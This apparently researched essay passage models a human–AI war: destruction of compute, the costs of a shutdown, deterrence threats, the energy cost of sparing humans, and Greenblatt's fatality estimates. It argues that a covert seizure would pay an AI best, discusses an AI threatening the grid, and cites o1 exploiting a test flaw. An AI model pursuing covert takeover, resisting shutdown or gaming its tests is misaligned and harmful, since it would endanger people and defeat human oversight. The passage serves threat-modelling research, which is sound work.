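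The winner might have to keep spending on defence after the war. The United States still spent $916 billion on its military in 2023, long after it overthrew the Iraqi government, because it had other rivals. An AI that defeated humans might have to guard against other AIs. If humans won, they would have to stop anyone from building a similar AI, which could require inspecting chips and data centres permanently.

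These models are better at showing how costs change with relative strength than at predicting how large the costs would be. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions when they wrote, and nobody knows what a unit of an AI's effort would cost in a war. The simple contest's most serious omission is that war destroys assets, whereas in the formula the winner receives the whole prize intact. If the war ruined half of the prize, the expected net gain of an AI with a tenth of the humans' costs would fall from 83 units to 41, and cheaper weapons could never raise it above 50.

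## What a war would destroy

How much of the prize a war would destroy depends on what equipment an AI runs on, how easily that equipment breaks and how long it takes to replace.

### What an AI runs on in late 2026

An AI needs chips, buildings that house and cool them, and a steady supply of electricity. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. Much of this electricity ran ordinary computing, such as email and bank records. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world electricity demand.

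AI data centres had an estimated capacity of 29.6 GW in 2025, about as much as New York state draws at its peak. The world's AI chips are equivalent to an estimated 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Both estimates come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index.

No single site accounts for much of this. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the largest site in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. The next two are Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity equals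 only about 3.5 percent of the world's AI capacity in 2025, and the world total has since grown.

Ownership and production are much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, although it also began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. Spending is also concentrated. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft expect to spend close to $750 billion on AI-related investment in 2026.

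### Compute as prize and weapon

The two sides would fight over compute, which the AI would also use to fight. An AI needs chips to plan, write software and operate machines, so losing them would lower both its chance of winning and the value of what it could win.

Suppose that the prize V consists entirely of compute, that a war destroys a fraction d of it, and that the AI's effort a falls by the same fraction while the humans' effort h stays the same. In the simplest contest, the AI can then expect

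V × (1 − d) × a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + h)

before subtracting what it spends on fighting. The table uses a prize of 100 units. Its numbers are illustrative, as are all the worked examples in this section.

| Compute destroyed | Equal AI: chance of winning | Equal AI: expected prize | AI nine times as strong: chance of winning | AI nine times as strong: expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 90% | 90 |
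| 20% | 44% | 36 | 88% | 70 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 | 82% | 41 |
| 80% | 17% | 3 | 64% | 13 |

If the war destroys half of the compute, an AI that began as the humans' equal can expect 17 units instead of 50. Halving the prize alone would leave it with 25, and the rest of the loss comes from its weaker position in the fight. For an AI that began stronger than the humans, most of the loss comes from having less to win.

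The formula probably overstates the effect on the AI's chances, because human armies and governments use compute too. A war that destroyed both sides' chips evenly might not change the odds. An AI could also survive the loss of most of its compute if a copy remained on some machine, though it would have to run more slowly or in fewer copies.

### Strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases water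 used to fight fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Banking and payments were among the services that had outages (Kahn, 2026).

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres that can stand in for one another. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand, according to a company statement quoted in Help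 Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

After the first Bahraini zone failed, AWS began recommending that customers move to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An AI with copies in several countries could survive in the same way, losing only the damaged machines and whatever it had stored nowhere else. But the customers could move only because AWS had working data centres elsewhere with room for them, and a worldwide war might leave no region undamaged.

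The strikes show that a few hits can stop a region's computing for more than six months. They are a poor guide to how much equipment a war would destroy, because the published effects are lost services and lost data. A server that goes offline may only have lost power and not need replacing.

### How long replacement takes

Data centres are fairly quick to rebuild if everything that goes into them is available. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

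Their power supply can take longer. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission and use, are built to order. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, cites average waits of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. EE Power reported waits in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) reported, some American buyers of high-capacity units were waiting as long as four years. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* puts the wait for cables at two to three years, and at more than five for the direct-current cables that often carry power over long distances.

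Waits for new transformers have more than doubled since 2021 because demand has outrun the factories. Part of the wait is time in a queue, so a government could replace a few damaged transformers sooner by moving those orders to the front. That would not work if a war ruined hundreds at once, especially if it also damaged the factories that make them.

Chip factories are slow to build and easy to interrupt. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production. In the United States, the average rose to 918 days between 2010 and 2020. With design and permits included, an engineering firm quoted in Semiconductor Digest puts the total at 38 months in the United States, 34 months in Europe, and about 20 months for one very large factory in Taiwan.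 VerWey's average includes factories for older and simpler chips, and all of these figures apply only if the firms supplying the machinery are still in business.

A war could stop a chip factory without damaging the building. The machines are extremely sensitive to vibration and need a constant supply of water and electricity. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, three companies' chip factories shut down for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million. Destroying a factory would stop its production for years rather than weeks.

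Transport matters because much of this equipment crosses borders. Most trade in chips and chipmaking goods goes by air. One machine for printing the finest patterns on chips fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Repair crews can often patch a runway or road long before anyone can rebuild a factory, but replacement machinery can't arrive until the route reopens.

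Skilled people would take the longest to replace. An engineer with a four-year degree and five years of experience takes nine years to train, and an experienced team is harder to replace than an individual engineer. In Semiconductor Digest, an engineering firm cites experience as one of the main reasons Taiwan builds chip factories so fast. An AI that could do the engineers' work could copy their skill as quickly as a file. The engineers' deaths would therefore set back humans, and an AI that depended on them, for many years, but might hardly delay a self-sufficient AI.

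Adding these times together would usually overstate the delay. A company can put up a building while it waits for a transformer, so if the building takes two years and the transformer takes four, the site is ready after four. The times do add up when one step has to wait for another. If a chip factory could not be built until the local grid had new transformers, the same two steps would take six years.

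### Losing chips and losing factories

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute in use at the end of the year was new. If a war destroyed half of the year-end stock but no factories, nine months of production at the 2025 rate would replace it, provided there were buildings and power for the new chips.

A war might instead spare every chip in use but stop production for two years. The stock would then be a ninth of the size it would have reached by tripling each year, or a quarter of the size it would have reached by doubling. The slower rate may be more realistic, because the IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. At either rate, losing the factories would set the AI back at least twice as long as losing half of its chips, so an AI that wanted to grow would have more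 reason to protect chip factories than data centres.

A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of leading AI chips, even if no AI took part. In 2021, VerWey put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking by contract manufacturers at 92 percent, and Taiwan's TSMC still makes almost all leading AI chips. New factories elsewhere would take years to replace the lost supply. An AI that depended on these chips would therefore have an interest in preventing some wars between humans.

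### What human wars can show

The best general measurement of the damage from human wars is the fall of almost 10 percent in output that Federle and colleagues found in host countries, but a fall in output is not the same as a loss of equipment. Economists often describe production with the formula

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital, meaning buildings and machines, and L is labour. If a war destroyed 30 percent of the capital and killed nobody, output would fall by 11 percent. If it killed 30 percent of the workers and left the capital standing, output would fall by 21 percent. Read through this formula, a 10 percent fall in output could reflect the loss of 27 percent of the capital. Real wars also interrupt trade and take people away from their jobs, so the true loss of capital behind such a fall might be much smaller.

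The same destruction could reduce output more in an AI's economy than in a human one. If machines did all the work, they would make up both capital and labor, so losing 30 percent of them would lower output by 30 percent. But such an economy might recover faster. The stock of AI compute tripled in one year, while a country that loses its young adults waits about two decades for the next generation.

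The record of human wars probably understates what a war with an AI would destroy, for two reasons. Most wars are confined to a few countries, so a country that loses a power station or a port can buy replacements from countries at peace, much as AWS's customers moved their data. A war between humans and an AI might leave no country at peace. Governments also have the most reason to avoid the most destructive wars, so the wars that took place may have been less destructive on average than those narrowly avoided would have been. On the other hand, states often fight over territory with armies, while an AI might be able to take control with much less damage.

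### How the form of the conflict changes the loss

An AI deciding whether to attack would care a great deal about how much survived the war. Suppose 100 units are at stake and the AI would win with a probability of 0.9 whatever form the war took. Fearon's model implies that the most humans can keep in a settlement is what remains after the AI gets as much as it would expect from war.

| Form of conflict | Share of the prize destroyed | War payoff of a self-sufficient AI | Most that humans could keep |
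|---|---|---|---|
| Open fighting that wrecks equipment | 50% | 45 | 55 |
| War that kills people and leaves equipment standing | 5% | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| Covert seizure | 2% | 88.2 | 11.8 |

In a covert seizure, the AI gains control of computers, companies or money before their owners notice. Nearly everything survives, so the risk of wasting resources does little to protect people. That risk also does little to prevent a war that would kill people and spare machines. Such a war's losses would be small if counted only in equipment, but it would be by far the worst of the three for humanity.

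The middle row would be very different for an AI that depended on people to run power stations and repair cooling systems, because the surviving equipment would soon stop without them. If the equipment then kept only a tenth of its value, the AI's war payoff would be 9 units, the lowest of any form of war in the example.

The owners might discover a covert seizure halfway through and start an open fight. If the chance of this were 40 percent, the AI could expect 0.6 × 88.2 + 0.4 × 45 = 70.9 units. That is still more than it could expect from open fighting, so an AI would probably try to take control quietly if it could. People would also rather win without open fighting. Switching an AI off while that is still easy is about the least destructive war either side could win, and it leaves all of the hardware in human hands.

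### What a shutdown would cost people

Shutting down the AI would harm people even if nothing were broken, because they use the same machines and power lines. Epoch AI notes that one data centre can run many workloads at once or be divided among several customers. Unless the operators could isolate the AI's chips, they would also have to shut down computing that hospitals, shops and banks rely on.

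Cutting off the electricity could do more harm. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports that 19 of 21 large AI data centres being built in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A data centre and a nearby city often draw on the same grid, so cutting power to one could black out the other. Some new sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of these at data centres by 2030. Operators could switch off such a site without blacking out a city, but it would also keep running if the grid failed.

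The cost of a shutdown has to be weighed against what it might prevent. It is worth ordering if

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the AI would otherwise take over, s the chance that the shutdown stops it, L the loss from a takeover and C the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that turning off most networks lowered world output by a tenth for a month. C would then be about 0.8 percent of one year's output. If a takeover would cost people all their future output, L is worth 20 years of output at a discount rate of 5 percent. With an even chance of success, the shutdown is worth ordering if the risk of a takeover is above about 1 in 1,200. If stopping the AI required a power cut that halved output for three months, C would be 12.5 percent of a year's output, and the risk would have to exceed 1 in 80.

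These thresholds are low, but they don't count the people who would die if water, heating and hospitals lost power. They also assume a single alarm. A government that ordered the cheaper kind of shutdown 20 times in a year would lose nearly 17 percent of that year's output, and the public probably wouldn't tolerate that for long. Whoever gives the order can expect blame for the outage and little credit for preventing a disaster, because the public won't have seen the disaster happen.

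Keeping AI systems off would cost more than turning them off. At a 5 percent discount rate, if AI systems supplied 5 percent of world output and nothing could replace them, a permanent shutdown would cost as much as losing one year of world output. If they supplied half, it would cost as much as losing ten years. The cost of a permanent shutdown therefore rises as people rely more on AI, even if the systems can still be turned off.

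### Threats to destroy assets

Since a more destructive war is worth less to the AI, people might protect themselves by threatening to wreck what it wants. In the earlier example with a stake of 1, the AI held 0.5 and could expect 0.72 from war. Suppose that humans threaten to destroy half of whatever is left if they find themselves losing. An AI that was sure they would do it could expect only 0.36, and would be better off keeping the peace. If it put the probability at r, it would expect

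0.72 × (1 − r/2)

which is less than 0.5 only if r is above 61 percent. The AI doesn't have to be certain, but it has to think the threat more likely than not.

People's threat to wreck the power stations and chip factories is more believable the less they would have left if they gave in. If they expected to keep 10 units after a defeat, but only 4 if they wrecked the facilities first, they would have good reason not to do it. If they expected to be left with nothing, they would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. An AI that people expect to be ruthless therefore faces a more believable threat than one they expect to spare them. It could weaken the threat by promising to leave them enough to live on, if they believed the promise.

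People would also have to agree to carry out the destruction. A company might refuse to ruin its own data centres, and a government might hope that another country would do it. Handing the decision to an automatic system would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the assets when there was no war. Spreading out or burying data centres also weakens the threat. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were considering both for a large AI project, to protect it against attacks like Iran's.

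An AI could also threaten, for example, to attack the electricity grid. The threat would be hard to believe from an AI that depends on the grid, since it would lose its own power supply. A self-sufficient AI with separate generators would lose much less by carrying out the threat, and a space-faring AI might lose almost nothing.

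## What it costs an AI to leave humans alone

An AI that never fought humans would still give something up, because people would go on using energy and land that it could use itself. How much it gives up depends partly on what leaving them alone includes. Keeping people's bodies alive takes little energy, but keeping Earth's farmland, climate and sunlight as they are could take a great deal. How much the loss matters also depends on the AI's resources. What people need could exceed everything an early AI controls, yet be a tiny fraction of what a space-faring one controls.

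### Human energy needs

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. People's machines use far more than their bodies. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. Another common figure is 18 terawatts.

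| What the AI controls | Power | 800 GW for human bodies, in comparison | 20 TW for all human energy use, in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data centre in 2025 | 55 GW | 14 times as much | 360 times as much |
| An industry as large as humanity's today | 20 TW | 4% | 100% |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 TW | 0.0005% | 0.01% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 2 parts in 10^15 | 5 parts in 10^14 |

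The item in the top row isn't a burden on a dependent AI, because people generate the electricity it runs on. The item in the next row matters most for a self-sufficient AI, which would compete with people for the same power stations.

People's bodies burn 800 gigawatts, but supplying that energy as food takes more. As an illustration, suppose an AI grew crops under lamps and 1 percent of the electricity ended up in something edible. Feeding everyone would then take 80 terawatts, four times all the energy people use now.

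### Land and heat

At Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would occupy 6.2 million square kilometres. That is about 4 percent of the world's land, or more than 5 percent if ice, desert and other barren ground are excluded. Farming now takes up about a third of all land, and few places have soil and water as good as Bangladesh's. An AI that left people enough land to feed themselves in the usual way would therefore give up much more than 4 percent. Even 4 percent is more than the 3 percent that the strongest AI in the earlier bargaining example would concede without a fight, although land is only part of what the two sides would divide.

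Keeping Earth cool could cost a self-sufficient AI more than the land. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can radiate more heat into space only by getting warmer. Fuel and nuclear fusion add to the heat that arrives from the Sun, whereas a solar panel mostly uses energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The extra heat that would warm it from a temperature T to T + ΔT is therefore about

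120,000 TW × [((T + ΔT) / T)^4 − 1]

with temperatures in kelvin. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, so 3 degrees of warming corresponds to roughly 5,000 terawatts, or 250 times present human energy use.

Machines might tolerate far more warming than people could. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth to the boiling point of water at about 22,000 times present energy use. Demand that grew at 15 percent a year would reach that limit in 67 years. They start from the colder temperature Earth would have without its atmosphere's warming effect. Starting from Earth's actual average of 288 kelvin roughly halves the limit, to 11,000 times present use. An AI that held warming to 3 degrees for people's sake would therefore give up about 98 percent of the fusion power it could otherwise use on Earth. The calculation is rough and leaves out feedbacks, such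 as extra water vapour, that would make the planet warm faster.

The loss would be small if the AI could move its industry into space before reaching the lower limit, but very large if it could not leave or wanted to use Earth as fast as possible before leaving. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth both more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight. He said so in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

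### Earth's sunlight

A space-faring AI could collect energy near the Sun, which might leave Earth in the dark. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface would power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. There it would become collectors that power more mining. Each round would take five years, and the collectors would turn a third of the light they catch into useful power. Because each round would make the next one larger, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

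The finished collectors would completely surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, so they would lie between the Sun and Earth. Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight for about three decades and then lose most of it within a few years, so people who watched only the sky would have little warning.

The light itself is a tiny part of what the AI would collect. Earth has a radius r of 6,370 kilometres and lies at a distance d of 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts a share of

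r² / (4 × d²) = 4.5 parts in 10^10

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had 170 billion dollars, for 77 of them.

Leaving a gap in the collectors would lose the AI more sunlight than that. Earth moves around the Sun, so collectors that can't steer would have to stay out of a complete ring. To leave the whole Sun visible from Earth, the ring would have to be about 850,000 kilometres wide, which is 0.7 percent of the collecting area. A ring only as wide as Earth's outline seen from the Sun's centre would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the area, but it would let through less than 1 percent of the usual light because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Collectors that could steer around a moving hole would give up only about 1 part in 70,000. The AI could also leave no gap and send light to Earth with mirrors, which would bring the loss close to Yudkowsky's figure.

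People would also need protection from the collectors' heat. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes how the waste heat from such a structure would act as a greenhouse for the whole inner Solar System. If the collectors radiated all of the Sun's energy as heat, evenly in every direction, and Earth still received its normal sunlight, Earth would absorb about 2.4 times as much energy as it does now and warm by roughly 70 degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI would have to aim this heat carefully. They think it could probably preserve Earth, but that doing so would take effort.

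### Why most of the cost falls early

By the time an AI could block the Sun, it would have so much energy that the amount people need would hardly matter to it. Leaving people that amount would slow its growth more in its early years, because it would have less energy to spare.

Suppose that an AI's industry doubles in a time T if all its power goes into expansion. People take a fixed amount of power, equal to a share s of what the industry has at the start. The industry eventually runs behind by

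delay = T × log2(1 / (1 − s))

A 20-terawatt industry that doubled every year and set aside 800 gigawatts for people would have s = 0.04. Even if it supplied people forever, it would be about three weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. If people took half of its initial power, the delay would be a year. If the industry grew to 20,000 terawatts before it began to supply the 800 gigawatts, the delay would be only half an hour.

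Faster growth also shortens the delay. The 20-terawatt industry would lose less than two days if it doubled every month. This helps explain why Christiano thinks that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by only hours or days under MIRI's picture of very rapid progress. His own guess is more like a month than a year.

Soares says an AI could also burn living things for fuel. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. If the ground receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, burning all the life on land would supply about 40 years of human energy use at the present rate. That would be a large gain for an AI in its first years, but a complete set of collectors around the Sun would collect as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

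### What a delay would cost

A delay has a lasting cost even for an AI that expects to exist for billions of years. The universe is expanding, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could travel about 13 billion light years, measured by today's distances, and reach 4.1 billion galaxies. Each year of delay shortens that reach by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of distance, the share of galaxies lost is about

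3 × (delay in years) / 13 billion

The last column of the table assumes that each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, about 250 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 days | 1 part in a trillion | 1 billion |
| 1 month | 2 parts in 10^11 | 20 billion |
| 1 year | 2 parts in 10^10 | 230 billion |
| 4.4 years | 1 part in a billion | 1 trillion |

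Christiano guesses that killing people could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a similar estimate in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The table supports the conversion from length of delay to share of resources lost. The length of the delay is still a guess because it depends on how fast the AI's industry grows and how much of Earth the AI leaves alone.

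The AI would need even fewer resources if it preserved people but not their planet. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run the scans as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources. A low estimate for keeping people alive may therefore leave out the resources needed to let them live as they do now.

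Delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier for guarding and shutdowns, an AI that waited a month would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it expects to gain, around 200 million times the share of galaxies lost. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make an AI less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal, because it would care less about resources it could obtain only later.

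Rivalry could make a short delay matter even to a patient AI. If two equal AIs doubled their industries every year and one fell three weeks behind by feeding people, it would be 4 percent smaller than its rival. If slightly larger forces almost always won, it could lose everything. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by going a few days faster, but any one of them could get a much larger share by outpacing the others.

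### Guarding against people

If an AI left people alone, they might build a second AI that could threaten it. Soares argues that taking people apart for their materials would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. A commenter on his essay replied that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

The reply is too optimistic for present hardware. Guarding each person with one chip that draws a kilowatt would take 8 terawatts, ten times what human bodies use. An industry of 20 terawatts would use 40 percent of its power on these guards, and if it doubled every year, they would delay its growth by about nine months. If the AI had the Sun's whole output, the same guards would use only 2 parts in 10^14 of it.

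An early AI might avoid most of this work by monitoring equipment instead of 8 billion people. A rival AI would need many advanced chips, so the early AI could inspect the few factories that make them and the largest data centres. This would also leave people freer, although they would have to give up control of the chip industry.

Guarding against people would not remove all the risk, and the AI could lose more from the remaining risk than from the guarding itself. A one in a million chance that people would build a rival that took everything would be an expected loss of a millionth of what the AI would otherwise have. That is about 50,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay. The AI would lose as little by sparing people as Christiano and Greenblatt estimate only if it could make them almost perfectly harmless.

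Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could leave humans alone. In his view, even a moderately advanced civilisation could do so using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one in a billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. He worries more about weak AIs, which might find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them.

### Whether an AI would pay a small cost

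An AI could have more than enough resources to spare people and still have no reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in a house would be easy, yet hardly anybody does it. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault gave 77 dollars to one random purpose after another, he would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts. There are many more possible purposes than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

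An AI that cared nothing for people would take what they have whenever

value of the resources − cost of taking them > 0

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's total wealth. People's share looks smaller next to a larger fortune, but the AI would still gain by taking it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares have formalised the argument. If the AI doesn't care about people, the condition leaves two ways for them to survive. The AI might lose more than it gained by taking their resources, or people might be worth more to it alive, as they would be if it needed their labour.

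The argument also assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky accepts that somebody could build an AI that took one small solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, but he expects its makers to consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also argues that training systems on harder and harder problems makes them more persistent. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer system that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing software, started the system itself and obtained the answer. This shows persistence within a task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky's point about the makers is stronger, because one unambitious AI doesn't stop other companies from building ambitious ones.

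Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI's slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Most societies would spend much more than that on causes such as the environment, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, because minds seem to form preferences in a messy way. Soares replies that making an AI care even a little, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether.

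In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter called it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small percentage of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1 percent of a fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they want variety or have had enough peaches. If an AI had to give up a galaxy to save Earth, it could like people and still prefer the galaxy. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to support one person, if turned into the best computer physics plausibly allows, could do as much computation in a second as all existing computers could do in 3 billion years.

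The disagreement can greatly affect what the AI does. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star as a gain of 1,000, and suggested that it would accept a slower expansion to avoid killing people. By these values, 8 billion lives are worth 8 million stars. Since a month's delay loses about 20 billion stars, the AI would wait only about 18 minutes. Another AI might also care only slightly about people, but reserve a billionth of its resources for them, however much it had. It could wait for more than four years, so it would be likely to save people, unlike the first AI.

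Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares slightly, in his sense, would give up a small share of its resources for humans, even if it could do a great deal with that share. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total good and harm, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Their concern for others limits what they are willing to do. His critics consider this a peculiarity of human minds and doubt that training would reproduce it in an AI. Humans show that such concern is possible, but they are only one species, and they have often destroyed other animals' habitats for modest gains. Because sparing humans would take so few resources, they are more likely to survive if the AI's concern takes the form Greenblatt describes, but this helps little if the AI weighs people against everything else it could do with those resources.

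If small motives matter, some of them could be dangerous. One of the critics suggested that an AI might have a slight wish to make Earth beautiful, save its ecosystems or fill it with intelligent life, and might kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, even if it destroyed Earth for some other purpose.

Someone other than humans might also offer the AI something in return for sparing humanity. Greenblatt considers trade with aliens that the AI meets later, as well as acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He gives a 75 percent chance that such trade would make it worthwhile for the AI to use more than one part in 10 billion of its resources to keep people alive, if the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.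 But a buyer might be content with scans of people's brains, and Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would kill people and keep their scans to sell to aliens. Nobody knows whether any buyers exist, so this protects people much less than if the AI had its own motive to spare them.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of people would die on average, and there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His estimates exclude cases where AIs gain power through trade and largely keep their side of the deals.

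He reached these figures by adding up several dangers. He estimated an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail to save them. Together, these give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone. He added a 4 percent chance of extinction because an AI actively wanted people dead, and about 5 percent from the takeover itself.

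The figures depend heavily on Greenblatt's view of AIs' motives. A reader who accepted the rest of the argument gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. In the later discussion on LessWrong, Greenblatt gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one part in 10 billion on people. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people, from 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent.

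The average of 50 percent combines outcomes in which nearly everyone lives with others in which everyone dies, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to survive. Those extremes may be more likely than anything between them. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and an AI that had spared them only because it gave up little by doing so might then decide to kill them.

Many of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate have nothing to do with the resources needed to keep people alive. He guessed that if expansion didn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, because killing them might help an AI win or hold on to power. He also pointed out that coups among humans kill surprisingly few people, since the plotters often do better by avoiding a massacre. Commenters replied that those plotters want a population to rule or need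 to sell goods to other countries, while an AI might need neither. Slight concern for people would do little to prevent these deaths, because an AI unsure of winning could improve its chances by several percent by killing people, and it would value that far more than the billionth of its resources it might be willing to use for them.

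## What an AI gains from trade with humans

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because they were useful to it. An AI that depended on human labour to keep running would lose that labour if it attacked, along with whatever people would have produced for it later.

The size of this loss depends on how long people would have stayed useful to the AI. Suppose that trade with humans brings an AI 30 units a year more than it could make without them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, trade that lasted forever would be worth 30 / 0.05 = 600 units today. If the AI could seize 400 units in a war that ended the trade, it would lose 200 by attacking. But if machines could replace human workers after ten years, the trade would be worth only about 232 units, and the AI would gain 168 by attacking at once. It would gain more by trading for ten years and then attacking, which would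 be worth about 477 units today if it could still seize the 400 units then. Dependence on people can therefore delay a war without preventing it. These numbers are illustrative, as are any others in this section that don't come from a named model.

### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could stay useful for longer than many expect. People may remain better than AIs at some valuable tasks. Even when AIs are better at everything, an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks, so it would pay people to do them. People would have what economists call a comparative advantage in those tasks, because they would give up less by doing them than the AI would, even if the AI could do them faster.

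| One hour of work by | Designs it could make | Repairs it could do instead | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| A person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

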